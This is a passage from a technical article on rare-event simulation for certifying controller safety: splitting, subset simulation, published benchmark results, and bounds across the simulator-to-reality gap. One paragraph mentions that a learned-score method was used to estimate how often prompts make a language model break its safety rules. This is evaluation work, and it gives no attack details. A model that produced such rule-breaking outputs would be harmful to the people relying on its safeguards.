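Estimating L from test runs doesn't work either, because the steepest slope among the runs is only a lower limit on L. Suppose the margin is 1 just outside a pocket and falls to zero over a distance of 0.001. Then L is at least 1,000, but you would see this only from runs in the pocket or on its edge, which are as hard to find as the failures. Betschinske and colleagues describe the same problem in scenario-based testing, where engineers assume that a car's behaviour varies smoothly between tested scenarios. They report that this assumption does not hold in general, and that a survey of the field found no method for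 ensuring it.

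## How does splitting reach rare failures in stages?

A tester who can't bound how fast the margin changes can still use margins to decide which runs to simulate further. Multilevel splitting keeps the runs that came closest to failure, generates variations of them, keeps the closest of those, and repeats until some runs fail. Unlike extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the data, splitting produces simulated failures.

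### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Choose margin thresholds c₁ > c₂ > … > c_m = 0. A landing whose margin is below c₂ also has a margin below c₁, and so on, so

p = P(below c₁) × P(below c₂, given below c₁) × … × P(below 0, given below c_{m−1}).

Nine factors of 0.1 make 10⁻⁹, and a few thousand runs are enough to estimate a factor of 0.1. Good thresholds are hard to guess in advance, so the adaptive form of the algorithm takes them from the results:

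1. Simulate N landings from the nominal distribution and compute their margins.
2. Set the threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, say 10%, fall below it. If that threshold is negative, use 0.
3. Discard the runs above the threshold.
4. Refill the set to N with variations of the remaining runs, accepting only variations that also fall below the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold is 0. The estimate is the product of the shares that fell below each threshold.

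Unlike the cross-entropy method, which also tightens a threshold in stages, splitting needs neither a proposal distribution nor importance weights.

There are two common ways to produce the variations. Splitting in the narrow sense returns to the moment when a run's margin first fell below the threshold and continues from there with new random gusts. Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), slightly changes all the random inputs of a run and simulates it again from the start. If the new margin is above the threshold, the method discards the new run and counts the old one again. The paper's examples include a five-storey building in an earthquake.

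### The ideal count

If all runs were independent, the squared relative error r² of the estimate would be about the sum of the stages' squared relative errors,

r² ≈ Σ (1 − p_k)/(N p_k),

where p_k is the probability of passing stage k. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use this approximation for failures in wireless networks. For p = 10⁻⁹ and nine stages of probability 0.1, each stage contributes 9/N, which adds up to 81/N. A relative error of 10% therefore takes N = 8,100 runs per stage, or about 73,000 in all. At one second per landing, that is 20 hours on one core. Plain sampling would need 100 billion runs, or about 3,200 years.

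| Stages | Probability per stage | Runs per stage | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 3 | 0.001 | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 8,100 | 73,000 |
| 18 | 0.32 | 3,900 | 70,000 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 3,000 | 90,000 |

The total number of runs depends little on the number of stages, as long as each stage is fairly likely. It also grows slowly as failures become rarer. Estimating p = 10⁻⁶ with stages of probability 0.1 takes about 32,000 runs, and estimating a probability a thousand times smaller takes 2.25 times as many.

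One version of the algorithm discards only the run with the largest margin in each round. *Moving Particles* (2014) gives this version's ideal squared relative error as p^(−1/N) − 1 for a set of N runs. The same example would then need a set of about 2,100 runs and 43,000 replacements, many of them partial.

### Related runs carry less information

The new runs are variations of old ones, so they are not independent. *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* (Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues, 2015) accounts for this by multiplying each stage's squared error by 1 + γ, where γ measures how much successive variations of the same run resemble each other. With γ = 2, the example needs three times as many runs, or about 219,000. In the worst case, every variation is identical to its original, so each surviving run appears ten times, γ is 9, and the total is ten times the ideal count.

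This gets worse with many random inputs in the original algorithm that subset simulation adapted. That algorithm tends to reject a change to hundreds of gusts at once, so the same run keeps reappearing. Au and Beck therefore changed the inputs one component at a time.

The factor 1 + γ still does not account for different survivors descending from the same earlier run. Papaioannou and colleagues report that the usual formula tends to understate the error for this reason. *Rare Event Simulation with Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, 2013) also treats the ideal sum as a lower limit, because the starting points become less independent from stage to stage.

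Suppose the landing controller can fail only from an unusual starting position that occurs in 1 in 1,000 landings. The first 8,100 runs contain about eight such starts. Restarting a run in mid-flight can't change where the landing began, so all the failures descend from those eight runs. Random variation in the number of such starts alone gives the estimate a relative error of about 35%, however many continuations the tester simulates.

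### The margin of an unfinished run

To restart a run from the right moment, the tester needs the run's margin at every time step. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) compute the margin of a partial run by applying the usual rules to the part simulated so far. For "always", the margin is the smallest value up to that point. They store the intermediate results, so updating the margin after each new step takes only the new state and the stored values.

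In the five-second landing used to introduce margins, the smaller of the two conditions' margins was 6, 4, 1.5, 0.8 and 1.6 at successive seconds, so the margin so far is 6, 4, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.8. If the current threshold is 2, the run crosses it at second 2, when the margin so far falls to 1.5. Each copy of the run keeps the flight up to that moment and continues with new gusts. The margin so far can never rise, so every copy stays below the threshold.

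Requirements of the "eventually" type cause a problem because their margin is the largest value so far. A robot that must eventually reach a goal has a negative margin until it arrives. Every run therefore crosses the threshold at time zero, so restarting from the crossing saves no simulation time, and a copy may still finish above the threshold. The four traffic rules that Innes and Ramamoorthy tested are all of the "always" type. For requirements with a deadline, López and Azarbahram suggest measures that include time, such as the time left before the deadline.

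Jegourel's earlier approach builds stages from parts of the logical formula, for example by requiring one condition, then two, then three. Because these stages can be too coarse, he also uses finer scores.

### What the simulator must provide

According to López and Azarbahram, the simulator must be able to pause and resume from its current state, and each continuation must use randomness independent of earlier runs. The saved state must include everything that affects the rest of the run. For a landing controller, this means the state of the aircraft, the wind and any internal memory of the network. If the saved state also includes the state of the random number generator, the tester must give the generator a new seed after each restart, or all copies will encounter the same gusts.

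Splitting does not work if all the randomness is in the starting state. In Bak and Tran's random simulations of the collision-avoidance networks, for example, only the starting states were random, so ten copies restarted from the same point in an encounter would end identically. The set would soon consist of repeated runs.

Subset simulation can still change the starting positions. It needs a known distribution for the random inputs and a simulator that produces the same run from the same inputs. Neither splitting nor subset simulation can return a real flight to an earlier state.

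### Lane changes with perception errors

Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a four-second motorway lane change in which a car must avoid a stationary obstacle and two merging vehicles. A neural network detects obstacles from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The simulator replaced this network with a statistical model of its errors, fitted to 65,500 entries from a driving dataset. The car's controller solves an optimization problem and is not neural. Each test began with 250 runs and discarded the 25 safest at each stage. The starting positions were the same in every run.

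| Traffic rule | Reference p (100,000 plain runs) | Splitting estimate | Plain estimate (250 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | (8.8 ± 6.2) × 10⁻³ | (12 ± 4.0) × 10⁻³ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | (1.5 ± 2.1) × 10⁻³ | 0 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | (4.7 ± 3.4) × 10⁻³ | 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | (35 ± 180) × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |

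The average splitting estimates for the first three rules are close to the reference values. A cross-entropy method that learned its proposal over ten stages of 250 runs was far less accurate. For the safe-distance rule, its estimate was about 1,300 times too low.

Splitting simulated more than its 250 starting runs, so it compares less favourably with plain sampling than it first appears. With 25 replacements per stage, reaching p = 2.0 × 10⁻³ takes about 59 stages and 1,500 partial reruns. If the printed spreads are standard deviations, plain sampling would match them for the first three rules with about 240, 450 and 310 full runs. The ideal formula gives a relative error of about 15% for these tests, but the spreads are 70% to 105% of p.

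For the rarest rule, the estimate was seven times too high, although the reference comes from only about five failures. The paper reports five repetitions, but the spread it prints for this rule is too large to be their standard deviation, so the printed spreads may mean something else.

The result for this rule also depended on how many runs each stage discarded. Discarding very few or very many led to what Innes and Ramamoorthy call extinctions, in which all the runs in the set have the same margin, so the algorithm cannot choose between them.

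### A neural network that drives, and a plane that perches

Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, change the random inputs instead of restarting runs. Suppose the inputs are standard normal variables and **w**₀ is the list of inputs for a run below the current threshold. The algorithm draws a fresh list **w**₁ and considers the points

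**w**(θ) = **w**₀ cos θ + **w**₁ sin θ.

The points **w**₀ cos θ + **v** sin θ, where **w**₀ and **v** are independent lists of standard normal values, form an ellipse through **w**₀. Because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, each mixture is also a standard normal list. The algorithm simulates some points on the ellipse and picks one at random from the part where the margin is below the threshold. Each stage keeps about half of the runs. For other distributions, a normalizing flow turns normal variables into realistic disturbances.

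In one test, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove a simulated car in closed loop through merging traffic. The car had 240 lidar rays with random errors at each of 200 steps, for a total of 48,000 random inputs. A run failed if the car stayed too slow for too long or did not collect enough reward, which often meant a crash. The other test used a conventional controller to land a small plane on a wire like a bird.

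| System | Random inputs | Estimate by stages (runs) | Plain estimate (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network driving a car | 48,000 | 0.5% (13,449) | 0.4% ± 0.05% (13,449) |
| Plane with uncertain starting position | 2 | 0.85% (8,880) | 0.60% ± 0.08% (8,880) |
| Plane with noisy control surface | 67 | 0.026% (18,189) | 0.13% ± 0.02% (50,000) |

Scher and colleagues chose failures common enough to check by plain sampling, so these tests can't show whether the method needs fewer runs for rare ones. The last estimate is a fifth of the true value. Plain sampling with the same 18,189 runs would have produced about 24 failures, with a relative error of about 20%. Many of the failing flights had a negative disturbance 0.21 seconds after the start, and a failure that depends on one such moment may give the search little guidance. Scher and colleagues say the method may not work for chaotic systems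 or for abrupt, sparse failures.

Another test used an artificial problem with two random inputs and two equally likely failure regions, where p is as low as 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. The search reached both regions, while plain sampling with the same number of runs sometimes found neither.

### Learning how close a run is to failure

For some systems, nobody knows which quantity would show that a failure is near. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the margin with a score learned from data. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to those of known failures. Subset simulation then uses the score to set its thresholds.

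They tested it on an image classifier that misreads handwritten digits when noise changes the pixels. The average failure probability over 100 images was about 4.0 × 10⁻³, estimated from a million plain samples per image. The learned scores gave average errors of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ or less, using 660,000 to 715,000 queries. Subset simulation with a conventional measure averaged 9.6 × 10⁻³, more than twice the true value. But failures this common don't need a special method, since 660,000 plain queries would produce about 2,700 of them.

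Building the score requires labelled failures, which a tester lacks when a controller fails once in a billion landings. Kinds of failure missing from the labelled examples may not score highly. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to prompts that make a language model break its safety rules. They corrected the estimate using the score's measured precision (the share of high-scoring cases that are failures) and recall (the share of failures that score highly). When the style of attack changed, the old correction gave an error of about 42%. Recalculating it from labelled examples of the new style reduced the error to 2.9%.

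### What the proofs guarantee

Much of the theory assumes an ideal case in which the algorithm can draw independent runs from exactly those below a threshold, in their natural proportions. For this case, *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is unbiased however many runs each round discards. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015) proves that the estimate's error is approximately normal for large N, which justifies the usual confidence intervals. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that real applications rarely meet the ideal assumption.

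If a test did meet this condition, splitting could produce a certificate. The tester would fix nine thresholds in advance, draw 8,100 independent runs for each stage, apply the exact binomial bound to each stage with an allowed error of δ/9, and multiply the nine bounds. If 10% of the runs passed at each stage, the upper bound on the failure probability at δ = 0.05 would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹, from only about 73,000 runs.

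*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) drops the ideal assumption. It covers systems that evolve in discrete time steps, as simulators do, with runs restarted using independent random numbers. The estimate is then unbiased for any measure of closeness and any number of runs, if the algorithm handles runs with equal margins correctly. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) extends the normal approximation to restarted trajectories, again for large N. Subset simulation in its usual form has a small bias that shrinks as 1/N, which Papaioannou and colleagues consider negligible compared with the random error.

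None of these results limits how far the estimate can fall below p for a given finite N. But by Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds p/δ with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is at least a twentieth of the estimate. This lower bound can show that a controller misses its target.

The guarantees in *SCARCE* and by Scher and colleagues also limit only the chance that the estimate is too high. Wang and colleagues prove a limit of the same form that holds at every stage, assuming that no stage's estimate is too high on average. For linear systems, Scher and colleagues calculate that with ten stages of 250 independent runs, the estimate has at most a 0.25% chance of exceeding twice p. Certifying a controller requires a limit on the chance that the estimate is too low, and Scher and colleagues' estimate for the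 plane with a noisy control surface was too low.

### A failure without warning

Suppose the landing controller can cause a crash in two ways. In rough weather, the margin can shrink gradually until the aircraft crashes, which happens once in a billion landings. In one landing in a million, whatever the weather, a measurement crosses a value at which the network's output jumps, and the aircraft swerves off the runway in the last second. Until then, its margin looks like that of any other landing.

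The first 8,100 runs have only a 0.8% chance of including such a swerve. If they don't include one, the later stages concentrate on rough weather. Those stages total fewer than 65,000 runs, each with at most a one-in-a-million chance of swerving, so the test misses the swerve at least 93% of the time. When it does, it estimates p at about 10⁻⁹ with an apparent relative error of 10%, although the true value is a thousand times higher. A plain test of 3 million runs would have a 95% chance of finding the fault.

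If the first batch contains a swerve, that run survives every stage, and its copies also crash because they restart after the swerve has begun. After a few stages, these copies make up most of the set, and the estimate is about 1/8,100, or 120 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but almost never in a single test. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues discuss a milder form of this effect, known as apparent bias. They suggest repeating the estimate with different measures of closeness, since the resulting estimates should agree on average. This helps only if at least one measure gives some warning of the failure.

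Exact sampling would find the swerve. Landings below the third threshold make up 1 in 1,000 of all landings, so 8,100 independent draws from them would include about eight swerves. Restarted runs can't replace these draws, because landings in rough weather are no more likely to lead to the swerve than ordinary ones.

The margin can also be a misleading guide to failure. Headwinds might reduce it quickly without ever causing a crash, while tailwinds hardly affect it until they become dangerous. The early stages would then fill with headwind landings and discard the tailwind landings that lead to failure. *Subset sampling method*, from the documentation of the OpenTURNS statistics library, notes that researchers have constructed problems of this general kind, in which subset simulation does not converge to the true probability. It advises analysts to avoid such errors by using what they know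 about the system's physical behaviour.

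## What does a certificate from simulation say about the real system?

Plain counting, importance sampling and splitting all measure how often a controller fails in the simulator, which may differ from how often it fails in use. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) bounds a robot's failure probability from simulated runs, assuming that the simulator exactly represents the random dynamics the robot meets in use, including the uncertainty about its starting state.

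A simulator can miss this condition because its physics is wrong, for example in how the air close to the runway changes the lift. The nominal distribution can also be wrong, for example if strong crosswinds are more common than the wind model assumes.

### Adding the gap to the failure probability

The total variation distance η between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Failure is one such event, so

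p_real ≤ p_sim + η.

The two sides are equal if every episode that the simulator leaves out ends in a crash. Certifying a target ε therefore requires a simulated failure probability of at most ε − η, and the zero-failure test takes 3.0/(ε − η) simulated runs at δ = 0.05. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and η half as large, that is 6 billion runs. If η is as large as ε, no number of simulated runs is enough. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) reaches the same limit when computing sets that a deployed system should stay inside.

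Slight modelling errors can make η large. If a landing has 200 independent gusts and the simulator's average gust is wrong by 1% of a standard deviation, η is 5.6%.

Showing with real runs that η is below 10⁻⁹ takes as many runs as certifying the controller without a simulator. Suppose the simulator is perfect except that it lacks a rare kind of wake turbulence, which causes a crash in one real landing in a billion. Real and simulated landings look the same until an aircraft meets that turbulence, and it takes 3 billion real landings to have a 95% chance of meeting it.

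Some methods measure the gap between the simulator and the real system directly. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) compares the real system's output with the model's for N sampled states and commands. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the difference for a new sample exceeds the largest one found with probability at most ε. This is the zero-failure formula again. Suppose a team flies 299 real landings, simulates each one in the recorded conditions, and finds that the real and simulated touchdown points are at most 8 metres apart. With 95% confidence, the difference exceeds 8 metres in at most 1% of landings. The team can count every simulated landing within 8 metres of the zone's edge as a failure, but it must add the 1% to the resulting failure rate.

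*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between the simulator and the real system over the entire state space, with a stated confidence. The proof covers only the average over the noise, so the bound does not limit how often an extreme gust carries the vehicle far from the simulator's prediction.

### Small errors in the tail

Errors in the nominal distribution matter more as the target gets stricter. Suppose the controller fails when a normally distributed disturbance exceeds a fixed limit. The table shows the factor by which the failure probability rises if the real standard deviation is larger than the simulated one.

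| Real standard deviation | Simulated p = 10⁻³ | Simulated p = 10⁻⁶ | Simulated p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% larger | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10% larger | 2.5 | 7.8 | 25 |
| 20% larger | 5.0 | 37 | 290 |

At a simulated failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the limit lies 6.0 simulated standard deviations from the mean. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger, the same limit is only 5.45 real standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

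The two FAA wind models differ far more than this. The standard deviation of vertical gusts is 70% larger in one than in the other. A landing controller that fails only in gusts beyond six standard deviations of the milder model has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ under that model and 2 × 10⁻⁴ under the harsher one.

Measuring gusts is easier than waiting for crashes. If the wind model is right, about 13,500 independent measurements are enough to show with 95% confidence that the standard deviation is at most 1% larger than assumed. But the most extreme of those measurements would typically lie about four standard deviations from the mean, so they provide little evidence about whether the distribution is still normal at six, where the failures occur.

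### Density ratios and worst cases

A tester who knows more about the gap than its size can get a tighter bound. If the real density of every episode is at most Λ times its simulated density, then

p_real ≤ Λ × p_sim,

and certifying ε takes 3.0 × Λ/ε simulated runs. With Λ = 25, a target of 10⁻⁹ takes 75 billion runs. This requires that the simulator can produce everything that happens in reality, because an episode with a simulated density of zero has no finite ratio.

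The ratio is unbounded even in the example with the wider normal distribution. It is 21 at six simulated standard deviations and about 5,300 at ten. The tester can bound the ratio by 64 up to seven standard deviations and add the real probability of larger values, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, to the resulting bound on the failure probability.

When the tester doesn't know which episodes are more common in reality than in simulation, they can only assume that the real distribution lies within some distance of the simulated one, and certify the worst case. Hashemi and colleagues measure this distance by an f-divergence, which is an average of a function f of the density ratio. Total variation distance and relative entropy are both f-divergences. For relative entropy, the worst case is the largest failure probability p_real with D(p_real, p_sim) ≤ τ, where D is the function in Chernoff's bound and τ is the assumed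 distance.

The next table applies four assumptions to the same gap, a real standard deviation 10% larger than the simulated one. All four assumptions are true, and the simulated failure probability is 10⁻⁹ in each row.

| What the tester assumes | Resulting bound on the real p |
|---|---|
| The disturbance is normal, with a standard deviation 10% larger | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The density ratio is at most 64, apart from cases with real probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
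| The relative entropy is at most 0.0097 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The total variation distance is at most 0.046 | 4.6 × 10⁻² |

The worst-case bounds are loose because they allow the whole discrepancy between simulation and reality to fall on the failures. For a target of 10⁻⁹, even if the relative entropy is 10⁻⁸, the simulated failure probability must be below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, which takes about 180 trillion runs to show. The bounds are more useful for targets such as 5%.

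The user also has to supply the distance in Hashemi and colleagues' method, and *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Deshmukh and Lindemann, 2023) assumes that an upper limit on it is known. If the real distance is larger than that limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Adding a few real runs

Testers can also correct the simulator with a small number of paired runs, which they carry out in reality and simulate under matching conditions. Write Fᵢ for the real result of pair i, Gᵢ for its simulated result and G′ⱼ for the results of k further simulated runs. The method of control variates estimates the real average as

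(1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ.

The first sum corrects the simulator's bias, and the second uses the cheap runs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best weight β the variance is

(Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. However many simulated runs the tester adds, the variance can't fall by more than a factor of 1 − ρ².

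Simulation can save many real tests for everyday measurements. Luo and colleagues estimated the average distance between a self-driving car and the nearest other vehicle at intersections, using a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes. Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 paired scenes with 781 simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as 807 real scenes would. For a four-legged robot following velocity commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation hardly changed the variance of the estimate. They then trained a small model on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real result, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They equate this gain with 38% more real tests, but the variance fell by only about 6%, so the 38% seems to exclude the 50 training pairs.

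Prediction-powered inference uses the same correction, usually with β = 1. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine it with an interval that is valid for any number of runs, and test two neural controllers for a robot arm. One had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate and then had to handle other objects. With 60 real objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% interval for its average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Real trials alone would have needed over 25% more runs. (*Beyond Binary Success* applies the same kind of estimate to fine manipulation.)

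Simulation did not help evaluate the second controller in its easiest setting, where it scored 0.98 on average. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of −0.05, and the differences between them varied more than the real scores did. This setting is the closest to testing for rare failures, because the real runs contained few failures for the simulator to predict.

The guarantee also requires that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. The second controller's average simulated score was 0.82 on copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. If that difference isn't due to chance, it biases the estimate by about 0.05.

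None of these studies tried to certify a rare failure rate. The last column of the table gives the smallest failure probability that each study could have certified at δ = 0.05 if none of its real runs had failed.

| Study and task | Paired real runs | Extra simulated runs | Smallest certifiable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, car at intersections | 138 | 781 | 2.1% |
| Luo and colleagues, car on curves | 75 | 423 | 3.9% |
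| Luo and colleagues, four-legged robot | 200 | 400 | 1.5% |
| Badithela and colleagues, arm with new objects | 60 | 700 | 4.9% |
| Badithela and colleagues, arm with seven trained objects and new ones | 60 | 2,100 | 4.9% |

More simulated runs would not lower these figures if the method must stay valid even with a poor simulator. Suppose the real controller fails with probability just above ε, always in situations missing from the simulator. Its simulated results are the same as a perfect controller's, and it passes all n real runs with probability about (1 − ε)^n. A method that always certifies the perfect controller therefore needs (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which takes as many real runs as the zero-failure test.

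In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) run a betting test like Wald's, with the same threshold of 1/δ, against every candidate failure probability m at once. Before each real run, they set the stake using a bank of simulators, giving more weight to those whose predictions fit the earlier real results. Only real results change the gambler's money, so the certificate is valid with any simulators and at any stopping time, though poor simulators make it wider.

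A pass can multiply the gambler's money by at most 1/(1 − m), because with a larger stake one failure would leave the gambler in debt. After n passes the gambler has at most (1 − m)^(−n) coins, which can't reach 1/δ until n reaches the zero-failure count. A good simulator can bring the number of runs the test needs close to that count but never below it.

The gain can still matter within this limit. In tests that included a humanoid robot following joystick commands and a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum, Chen and Weng report intervals about 32% narrower than those of earlier methods for up to 30 real runs, and 10% narrower for up to 10 runs. The tests mostly measured errors and times rather than rare failures.

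### Updating the claim in service

After deployment, every flight is a real run, and the tester can keep updating an upper bound on the failure probability by using a test that allows checking after every result. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each make four landings a day with the same frozen controller, or 1.46 million a year. With the hedged version of Wald's test, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability per landing is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ after one year without a failure and 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ after ten. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would take about 2,300 years without a failure.

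Service experience can refute a claim much sooner. If the failure probability were 10⁻⁹, the chance of any failure in the first year would be about 0.15%. One failure in that year would put the 95% lower bound at 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, 35 times the target. The simulated runs may still have been correct for the conditions they covered, so the engineers should then look for what the simulator or its wind model left out.

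Monitoring can also apply to a flight in progress. Deshmukh and Lindemann's method predicts the rest of the trajectory and gives a probability guarantee on whether the system will meet its requirement. It can warn about that particular run, but the guarantee still depends on an assumed distance between design and deployment conditions.

### New surroundings and new software

A certificate covers one nominal distribution, so a change in the environment can invalidate it even if the controller stays the same. If a landing controller fails only in wind shear and has an overall failure probability of 10⁻⁵, that probability would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁵ at an airport where wind shear is five times as common.

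If the team has certified a separate bound for each kind of weather, it can recalculate the overall bound for new weather frequencies without more simulation. That doesn't work for conditions that the test never included. The designers of TCAS built in assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that suited the 1990s. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS now issues many unnecessary alerts as traffic has become denser, especially around busy airports.

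Some methods use existing data to evaluate a controller in a new place. *X4Val* (2026) estimates the average prediction error of a driving controller in Germany, which it treats as a new market with little testing. It does this by learning to predict real results from features of each scene. According to Chen and Weng, its guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples.

A software update changes the controller, so earlier runs did not test the current version. The team could run both versions on the same random draws. If their trajectories differ in a share d of episodes, the new version's failure probability is at most the old version's plus d. If an update leaves every command unchanged, d = 0 and the certificate still holds. Retraining changes nearly every command slightly, so d is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

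The simulator can also be less accurate for the updated controller. Engineers validate it on flights by the old controller, and the new one may make steeper approaches or sharper turns, where nobody has compared the simulator with a real aircraft. The gap η therefore applies only to one controller in one simulator, and the team has to check it again after an update.
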